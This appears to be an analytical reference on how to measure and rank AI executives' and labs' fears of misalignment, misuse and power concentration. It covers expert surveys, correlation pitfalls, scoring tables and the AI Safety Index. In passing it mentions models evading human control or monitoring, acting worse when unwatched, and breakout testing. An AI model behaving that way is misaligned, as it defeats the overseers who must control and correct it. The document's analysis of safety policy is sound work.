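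All three risks can have similar average ratings even if different experts fear each one. If half a panel rated misuse 5 and power concentration 1, and the other half did the reverse, both risks would average 3 and the correlation between their ratings would be −1. Experts in the Delphi study also rated only the risks in their own fields. Of the 272 experts, 80 claimed expertise in power centralization and 125 in misalignment, so the two averages come partly from different people.

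The survey asked all the experts to pick their top three concerns from the full list of 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, picked by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralization at 23.5%. These percentages don't show how the fears correlate, because anyone who picked three risks had to leave out the other 21.

Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so someone could calculate correlations between risk ratings among the experts who rated several risks. According to MIT Sloan, the "dangerous capabilities" category covers all three fears. The analysis should leave it out, because this overlap alone could make it correlate with each of them.

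### The largest surveys and their wording

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The latest survey, from 2024, is reported in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents and asked about separate scenarios as well as extinction. According to DailyAI, 86% of respondents were concerned about deepfakes, and over 70% were concerned about the manipulation of public opinion and about engineered weapons.

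Two common worries will overlap heavily even if they are unrelated, so a large overlap doesn't show that people who worry about one danger are more likely to worry about another. Of the respondents, 86% worried about deepfakes. If exactly 70% worried about weapons, and worrying about deepfakes made no difference to that, 60% would worry about both (0.86 × 0.70).

The survey also asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Like other single concern scales, this question doesn't separate the risks respondents had in mind. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained to Scientific American that the survey asked about extinction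 "without specifying by which mechanism".

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He objected that many of them were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that people will eventually build machines that outperform humans at every task, an assumption not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

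If Dietterich is right, the wording could distort correlations as well as averages, in either direction. Alarming questions might lead anxious people to give high answers to every question, which would make their fears look more closely connected than they are. But telling everyone to assume very powerful AI would make the connection look weaker, because it removes one of the main reasons some people worry about every risk and others about none.

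His refusal also illustrates a problem with who takes part. The survey invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly 14% of them answered. If sceptics were more likely to refuse, the results would overstate concern. AI Impacts checked for this, and Korzekwa and co-authors report that most groups responded at similar rates. This makes bias from differences between those groups less likely, but people within a group may still have refused because of their opinions.

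Wording does affect other answers in the same survey. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans in every possible task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable only by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats this 69-year gap as an example of how much framing can matter. A survey comparing the three fears would therefore need equally strong wording for each. Asking about "extinction" in one question and "too much influence for some companies" in another would partly measure people's reactions to the words.

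### Two clusters of beliefs

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides the best evidence that opinions about AI risk are correlated. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 responded, rating their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale.

Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that "we can always just turn off our AIs", and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The first group also tended to want AGI sooner and to know less about AI safety research.

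These clusters support a single scale for beliefs about control, but not for all three fears, because none of the nine statements concerns misuse or power concentration. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent wrote that the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" rather than evil AI. Someone with that view could easily fall into the "tool" cluster and look unconcerned.

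The correlations may also be modest. Field's diagram connects two beliefs if they correlate at 0.25 or more. At 0.25, one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, and a scale made from three statements that all correlated at 0.25 would have a reliability of 0.5.

Some of the pattern may come from combining different professions. AI safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, and their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 out of 5, against 3.57 for people in industry. They also disagreed much more strongly with the claim that people can always turn AI off. A small group that gives unusual answers to several questions can produce a correlation in the whole sample even if the answers are unrelated within each profession. For a study of executives, the correlations among industry respondents would be more relevant, but the sample included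 only about 18 people from industry.

### Whether there are only two camps

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues against dividing people who worry about AI into two camps. In the stereotype, the "Ethics" camp cares about present harms such as bias, inequality and power imbalances, while the "Alignment" camp cares about extinction caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals.

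If that stereotype were accurate, people who feared misalignment would tend not to fear concentrated power, and vice versa, so the two fears would correlate negatively. A single scale that added them together would then give similar scores to people with opposite fears.

Bristow and colleagues think the stereotype of two camps is wrong because people disagree on many separate questions. These include how soon AI could do most economically useful work, whether the concentration of power in AI companies is antidemocratic, and whether publishing powerful models poses a serious risk. Someone's answer to one question doesn't determine their answers to the others. Bristow and colleagues also list groups that fit neither camp, such as libertarians, security professionals and the open-source community.

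Their argument is mostly compatible with Field's two clusters, though it seems to conflict with them. The clusters are groups of beliefs, not people, and may be opposite ends of one range with many people in between. The standard deviation of answers to a statement would have been 2 if half the respondents had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed, and about 1.4 if answers had been spread evenly over the five options. In Field's results it was between 1.0 and 1.3 for every statement, so answers were more concentrated towards the middle than they would be in an even spread.

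Field's range also matches only one of the disagreements that Bristow and colleagues describe, the one about whether AI will escape control, which they call a root difference between the camps. Even within Field's nine statements, people's views on whether AI systems might have welfare that matters were only weakly related to their other answers.

Bristow and colleagues concede that people's positions may correlate with the division between Ethics and Alignment, but maintain that many people still don't fit it. This can be true even when the correlation is strong. If two fears followed bell-shaped distributions and correlated at 0.6, about 30% of people would be above average on one and below average on the other, or more than 800 people in a survey of 2,778 researchers. But Bristow and colleagues support their case with examples and maps of opinion, not measured correlations, so they don't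 show how many people don't fit the division.

### From thousands of researchers to a dozen executives

Suppose a well-designed survey of 2,778 researchers found that two fears correlated at 0.6. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.58 to 0.62, so the researchers could trust the result for people like their respondents. If a study of 12 executives found the same correlation, the interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.87, so the fears might be anything from almost unrelated to very strongly correlated.

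The correlation could also be weaker among executives than among researchers. Suppose researchers' fears correlate only because some researchers expect very powerful AI and others don't. If two fears each correlate with that expectation at about 0.77, they will correlate with each other at about 0.6 (0.77 × 0.77). Most heads of AI companies expect very powerful AI, and among people who share exactly the same expectation, the correlation in this example would disappear.

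The reasons people start AI companies could even make the correlation between these fears negative. In a hypothetical group of 100 potential founders, half fear rogue AI, half fear a rival's power, and the two fears are unrelated, so 25 people have both and 25 have neither. Everyone with at least one of the fears starts a company. Half of the 50 founders who fear rogue AI also fear a rival's power, compared with all 25 of the founders who don't, because people with neither fear didn't start companies. Among the founders, the two fears correlate at −0.5.

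Selection can change how much people worry. At a public event about AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a similar question about extinction or disempowerment was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference largely to the self-selected audience, along with changes in the question and the two years between the surveys. The audience's fears may still have correlated much as the researchers' did, but that would need checking.

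The executives' public statements aren't much help in checking whether people who fear one AI risk fear the others. LeCun, Suleyman, Amodei, Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg have each reached level 3 for power concentration in at least one text. If each executive is scored by their highest level, the scores for power concentration don't vary, so their correlation with any other fear is undefined. A finer scale or a larger group might reveal differences.

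One person can also change the correlation in a small group. If three executives rate both misalignment and power concentration at 1, four rate both at 2, and four rate both at 3, the correlation is 1. It falls to 0.56 if a twelfth executive dismisses rogue AI (0) but puts power concentration among the gravest risks (3), as LeCun has done. One such person among thousands of researchers would make no visible difference.

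Even if the fears reliably had a correlation of 0.6, ranking executives by their total score would produce many errors on individual fears. If all three fears correlated at that level and were normally distributed, the total score would put about 17% of pairs in the wrong order on any one fear, or about 11 of the 66 pairs among twelve executives. Someone studying the average opinion of thousands of researchers can often ignore such errors because many of them cancel out. But in a ranking of named executives, each error misstates which of two people is more afraid of a particular risk.

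## How a single score misranks executives and labs

Eight people are too few to reliably measure how the fears correlate, but they are enough to show how much a ranking depends on the rule used to produce it. The table below gives each person's most recent level for each fear, with the date. The coding is this reference's own, and other coders could reasonably change several entries.

| | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration |
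|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | 3 (late 2026) | 1 (October 2026, paraphrase only) | 3 (late 2026) |
| Amodei | 3 (September 2026) | 2 (September 2026) | 2 (September 2026) |
| Gates | 1 (September 2026) | 3 (September 2026) | Missing |
| Hassabis | 3 (February 2026) | 3 (February 2026) | Missing |
| LeCun | 0 (October 2026) | 1 (2026) | 3 (2026) |
| Musk | 3 (2026) | Missing | 3 (2016) |
| Suleyman | 3 (January 2026) | 3 (2023) | 3 (2023) |
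| Zuckerberg | 1 (September 2026) | 2 (August 2026) | 2 (September 2026) |

An executive's most recent level isn't always the best one to use. Zuckerberg's 2 for power concentration comes from a post and an interview a month after a long essay that scored 3, and Musk's 3 is ten years old. But always using the most recent level stops the coder from picking whichever text suits the conclusion.

### Four rankings of the same people

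The simplest ranking uses misalignment alone, which is roughly what people do when they ask whether an executive is a "doomer". Averaging the levels for all three risks, weighted equally, looks fairer. A coder could also use each person's highest level, since someone who greatly fears one risk is worried, whatever they think of the others. Another option is to count warnings, meaning every 2 or 3 in a person's full profile, including older texts. The averages below leave out missing levels.

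| | Misalignment only | Average level | Highest level | Number of warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Joint 1st | Joint 4th (2.33) | Joint 1st | 2nd (7) |
| Amodei | Joint 1st | Joint 4th (2.33) | Joint 1st | 1st (12) |
| Gates | Joint 6th | 6th (2.00) | Joint 1st | Joint 6th (3) |
| Hassabis | Joint 1st | Joint 1st (3.00) | Joint 1st | Joint 4th (4) |
| LeCun | 8th | 8th (1.33) | Joint 1st | Joint 6th (3) |
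| Musk | Joint 1st | Joint 1st (3.00) | Joint 1st | 8th (2) |
| Suleyman | Joint 1st | Joint 1st (3.00) | Joint 1st | Joint 4th (4) |
| Zuckerberg | Joint 6th | 7th (1.67) | 8th | 3rd (5) |

LeCun's and Musk's ranks change the most with the scoring rule. LeCun comes last on misalignment and on the average, but his fear of control by a few companies ties him with Amodei on the highest-level rule. Musk is joint first on three rules but last on the number of warnings, because his profile contains only two. Zuckerberg comes last on the highest-level rule but third on the number of warnings, mostly because one long essay covered all three fears.

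Counting warnings largely measures how much a person publishes and how much of it the coder reads. Amodei leads with 12 warnings because he discussed all three fears in each of four long texts. The highest-level rule hardly separates anyone. Seven of the eight people tie at 3, and all eight would tie if the coder used Zuckerberg's August essay instead of his September remarks.

Missing levels make the averages less certain too. Hassabis averages 3.00 over two fears. If he dismissed power concentration in an interview, his average would fall to 2.00. Gates's average could range from 1.33, the same as LeCun's, to 2.33, the same as Amodei's and Altman's.

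### How the weights decide the order

Equal weights are only one choice. In general, a coder gives each fear a weight, with the three weights adding up to 1, and calculates:

score = (misalignment weight × misalignment level) + (misuse weight × misuse level) + (power weight × power level)

Suppose executive A has levels of 0 for misalignment, 1 for misuse and 3 for power concentration, the same as LeCun, and executive B has 2, 1 and 0. With equal weights, A averages 1.33 and B averages 1.00, so A ranks first.

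Now suppose the coder gives misuse a weight of 0.2 and misalignment a weight of *w*, which leaves 0.8 − *w* for power concentration. The scores become:

A = 0.2 + 3(0.8 − *w*) = 2.6 − 3*w*

B = 2*w* + 0.2

B overtakes A once *w* exceeds 0.48, although neither executive has said anything new. At 0.5, for example, B scores 1.2 and A scores 1.1.

If one executive's level is at least as high as another's on every fear, and higher on at least one, no set of weights can rank him below the other. The two tie if all the weight falls on fears where their levels are equal. If even one of his levels is lower, putting all the weight on that fear ranks him below the other.

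Five of the eight people have levels for all three fears, which makes ten pairs. Six pairs keep the same order whatever the weights, but four of those involve Suleyman, who has a 3 for all three fears and whose levels for misuse and power concentration date from 2023. The order of the other four pairs depends on the weights. Amodei and Altman tie when the weights are equal, and Altman moves ahead when power concentration weighs more than misuse. If misalignment and misuse weigh the same, LeCun overtakes Amodei once power concentration has more than two thirds of the total weight.

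Averaging also assumes that the step from 0 to 1 is as large as the step from 2 to 3, but the codebook only ranks a 3 as more serious than a 2. If levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 were instead worth 0, 1, 3 and 10 points, LeCun's equal-weight average would be 3.67 and Zuckerberg's would be 2.33, reversing their order. The six fixed pairs keep their order under any such change because it depends only on whose level is higher.

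Some weightings are still reasonable. For example, a foundation that funds only alignment research can rank executives by how much they worry about misalignment, as long as it doesn't present the result as a ranking of who worries most about AI overall.

### Who speaks for a lab

Ranking labs by what their leaders say also requires deciding whose statements to count and how to combine them, because a lab can have several prominent voices. In July 2025, when LeCun was still at Meta and arguing for open release, Zuckerberg wrote in a letter that the company must be careful about what it released openly. LeCun's level for power concentration was 3 and Zuckerberg's was 2. Averaging them would give Meta a 2.5, which matches neither man's view. Meta's level for misalignment would come from LeCun alone, because Zuckerberg didn't specify his safety concerns in the letter.

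Zuckerberg is the better choice because he decides what Meta builds and publishes. LeCun failed to persuade Meta's leaders to support an open project like Tapestry, so his statements are better evidence about the research he directed than about Meta's release decisions.

Other leaders speak for only part of a company or, like Gates, for no lab. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind but doesn't control how its parent company lobbies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on safety, reports a gap between his public messages and Google's political activity. Suleyman heads only Microsoft's AI division, and the index doesn't grade Microsoft.

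### What each fear should lead a lab to do

If leaders' fears shape what their labs do, different fears should produce different work. A leader who fears misalignment should fund alignment research, tests for deception and close monitoring of the models the lab's staff use. A leader who fears misuse should pay for filters that block help with biological weapons and restrict access to models that are good at hacking.

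Fear of power concentration should affect decisions about open release, government contracts and who can overrule the chief executive. How it affects them depends on who the executive fears will gain power. An executive who fears a few dominant companies may publish model weights, while one who fears a foreign state may guard them closely.

An executive who worries little about misalignment may therefore still do a lot to prevent misuse. Suppose Omar runs an AI lab, dismisses the idea of rogue AI and worries greatly about engineered plagues. His levels are 0 for misalignment, 3 for misuse and 1 for power concentration. He spends $200 million on biological safeguards and nothing on alignment research. A ranking of labs by their leaders' fear of misalignment would put Omar's last, and a health minister who trusted that ranking would avoid the lab doing the most to prevent a plague.

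Some safety work addresses several fears, so it is weak evidence of which one motivated it. Monitoring can catch a terrorist or a rogue AI agent, and protecting model weights from theft helps against both criminal gangs and armies. Testing whether a model behaves worse when given signs that nobody is watching is stronger evidence, because it mostly concerns misalignment.

### What the safety frameworks cover

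A lab's safety framework is its published set of rules for identifying dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards they require. OpenAI has two. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability. Fortune (2025) describes the dangers as help with biological weapons, help for hackers, and models that improve themselves and escape human control. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The severe harms it covers include a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

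OpenAI's governance framework is firmer on misuse than on loss of control. OpenAI calls the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", except where they concern self-improvement. The top tier describes a model so stealthy that monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the second of three tiers when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

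Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, the fifth version in less than five months, so coders need to date policies as carefully as they date interviews. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes sabotage and automated AI research. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has more than 60 pages on misalignment, including evidence that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

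The table adds the other three labs. Their entries come from the Future of Life Institute's summaries, except that the MIT study of corporate documents found cyberattacks in Google's framework. "Not mentioned" means the institute or GovAI doesn't mention the fear when describing the framework.

| Lab | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Loss of control, self-improvement | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation | Only through attempts to manipulate elections or undermine democracy |
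| Anthropic | Sabotage, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons | Not mentioned |
| Google DeepMind | Misalignment, risks from internal use | Cyberattacks, manipulation | Not mentioned |
| Meta | Loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons, which reviewers found inadequately covered | Not mentioned |
| xAI | Thresholds, but the summary names no specific risk | As for misalignment | Not mentioned |

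Automated research could also belong in the power concentration column. An AI that does its developer's research might escape human control, or it might obey and give the developer a lead no rival could close.

OpenAI's rules on manipulation would cover a politician who used its models to run a covert influence campaign, but not OpenAI itself becoming dominant by lawful means, which is closer to what Altman says he fears. A framework based on what a model can do is poorly suited to that danger, because the same model could be harmless or oppressive depending on who controls it and who can stop them.

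Fear of power concentration may therefore show up in other decisions. According to the Future of Life Institute, concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance led Anthropic to refuse the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, and it lost the contract. The refusal fits what Amodei wrote about governments that no longer need people to carry out their orders. The index's reviewers still criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school. When asked about such a strike, Amodei conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the system, but said the use hadn't crossed Anthropic's red lines.

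### How the AI Safety Index makes one grade

The Future of Life Institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. In 2023 its president, Max Tegmark, argued with LeCun about extinction. The institute leaves the grading to seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, who wrote the coffee robot example.

For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June and sorted it into six domains. The experts gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, and each expert decided how to weight the indicators within a domain. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the experts' grades to get a score for each domain. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

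The overall letter grade loses some of this information. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below 2.3, the value of a C+, and Google DeepMind scored 2.01, so Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) gave both a C. However, one sentence in the institute's own report gives OpenAI a C+.

The ranking of labs, like that of executives, depends on how the domains are weighted. xAI scores higher than Z.ai, a Chinese developer, on risk assessment (D− against F) and safety frameworks (D against D−). It scores lower on current harms (F against C−), where reviewers criticised it for its chatbot's reported mass generation of sexual images of children. The two companies' grades match in the other three domains. Z.ai finishes ahead overall, by 0.88 to 0.65, but anyone who cared only about risk assessment and safety frameworks would reverse the order. Different weights could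 also change first place, because Anthropic leads in five domains but OpenAI leads in risk assessment.

The six domains also don't correspond to the three fears. The risk assessment domain covers tests for both misuse and misalignment. Existential safety is the closest to misalignment, since it grades research and plans for controlling very capable systems. Power concentration appears only in a list of harms that the index doesn't measure well, although some indicators, such as military use and company structure, are relevant to it.

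A single score could misrank a lab whose leader fears power concentration most. Such a leader might publish his models' weights so that no company can control access to them. But one of the index's indicators is whether a company stops users from removing safeguards through further training, which is very hard once anyone can download the model. Mistral, a French developer of open models, came last and told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The complaint has some merit, but it doesn't excuse Mistral's lack of a safety framework, which a company can publish whether or not its models are open.

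### Comparing labs with their leaders

The next table sets the index's grades beside the leaders' levels, given in the order misalignment, misuse, power concentration.

| Lab and leader | Leader's levels | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Amodei | 3, 2, 2 | B− | D+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI, Altman | 3, 1, 3 | C+ | D+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind, Hassabis | 3, 3, missing | C | D | C (2.01) |
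| Meta, Zuckerberg | 1, 2, 2 | C− | F | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI, Musk | 3, missing, 3 | D | F | F (0.65) |

Ranking labs by their executives' fear of misalignment puts xAI above Meta, but the index ranks Meta above xAI overall and on safety frameworks, and gives both failing grades on existential safety. Despite Musk's testimony about rogue AI, the reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team or a procedure linking its danger thresholds to release decisions. Some of that may reflect secrecy, since xAI didn't answer the institute's survey and Meta did. Even so, a leader who expects catastrophe has an obvious reason to create such a procedure.

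Meta, by contrast, does more about misalignment than its leader's score suggests. Zuckerberg's most recent level for misalignment is only 1, yet Meta's framework has provisions on loss of control, and the company pays outsiders who find catastrophic flaws in its systems. The reviewers noticed that Meta took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a change of leadership. They don't say which departures or arrivals mattered, but LeCun left in late 2025.

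At OpenAI, the clearest gap between the executive's score and the company's conduct concerns misuse. In November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity and released it only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, which would explain the limited release. Altman's level of 1 would suggest a company that does little about hackers, so the release is another reason to doubt that level, which comes from a paraphrase.

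OpenAI's work on loss of control fits Altman's recent warnings much better. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, sets out early guidelines for the safety cases Altman described, including how to investigate incidents of misalignment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* also quotes an OpenAI post on self-improving AI, which warned that people could lose practical control as AI does more of the research.

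Altman's fear that one person could become too powerful has had less visible effect. The index's reviewers wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews dangerous models. In its November account, OpenAI says that this group "may" review its decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Someone with Altman's fear should want this kind of outside oversight, but it would restrain him more if it were compulsory.

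### Promises to pause

Google DeepMind and Anthropic seem to contradict their leaders on whether to pause AI development. The Future of Life Institute reports that Hassabis has said he would support a pause, while Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause unilaterally with a weaker one that depends on competitors, a month after Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*.

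A leader can want every lab to stop together and still refuse to stop alone, if he thinks doing so would give the lead to someone more reckless. But every lab can use that argument to wait for the others, and the reviewers worried that such conditions encourage a race to the bottom.

Anthropic has since delayed training without waiting for its rivals. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company postponed the initial training of its next models from November 2026 to January 2027 and moved dozens of employees to security and monitoring. Amodei said the delay was a precaution and that no incident had prompted it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) adds that Anthropic is preparing a policy proposal on the speed of AI research. Both developments fit Amodei's September essay on slowing down.

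Anthropic kept working on misuse at the same time, even though Amodei's level for misuse had fallen to 2. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. The goal was a system that could find everything its bug bounty participants could, and Anthropic finished almost three months early. This is further reason to think that Amodei's lower level reflects a short mention in one essay.

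Critics list decisions that suggest the opposite. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays a list by Nathan Calvin that includes $500 billion in computing deals and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied with his own list, which includes strict biological filters, a delay in releasing the Mythos model and support for export controls. Mowshowitz accepts that these were expensive for Anthropic.

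When both lists are sorted by type of fear, Amodei's is mostly about misuse and foreign states, while many of Calvin's complaints are about racing towards systems nobody can control. Both lists can be accurate. A single score for Anthropic would have to weigh one against the other, and a reader who saw only the score couldn't tell which had counted for more.

### Other reasons why policies differ

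Five labs are too few to show whether leaders' fears change what labs do. Four of the five leaders have a 3 for misalignment, so the only prediction we can draw from the levels is that Meta should do less on existential safety than the rest. Meta did finish in the bottom two, alongside xAI, but it would do so 40% of the time if fears had no effect and it were equally likely to finish in any position.

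The comparison isn't fully independent, because one of the ten indicators in the index's information-sharing domain is whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. That indicator would make up only 1/60 of the overall score if reviewers weighted the ten equally, but they were free to give it more. The dates also don't match perfectly, since the index stopped collecting evidence in June and several of the levels come from August or later.

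The law also makes labs' policies look alike, whatever their leaders think. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, saying it didn't meet the definition of severe harm, a decision Mowshowitz criticised in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI then brought manipulation back in the governance framework it wrote for regulators. Altman had meanwhile said that he worried about AI persuading people by accident, so his views may have played some part. But the new category mainly concerns deliberate campaigns, and legal requirements are a simpler explanation for its return.

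Staff and events also influence what chief executives sign and order. Safety researchers draft much of what a chief executive signs, and a leader may pick up a fear from the people he hired to study it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A chief executive with no personal fear of rogue AI would probably have ordered a revision too.

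The parts of a policy that go beyond the law are better evidence of what a leader fears. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework covers cases where its practices go beyond legal requirements, so a coder could compare the new version with the governance framework and set aside what they share. If the rest included a limit on what OpenAI's own leaders may do with its models, that would be much stronger evidence that Altman fears concentrated power than another interview about it.
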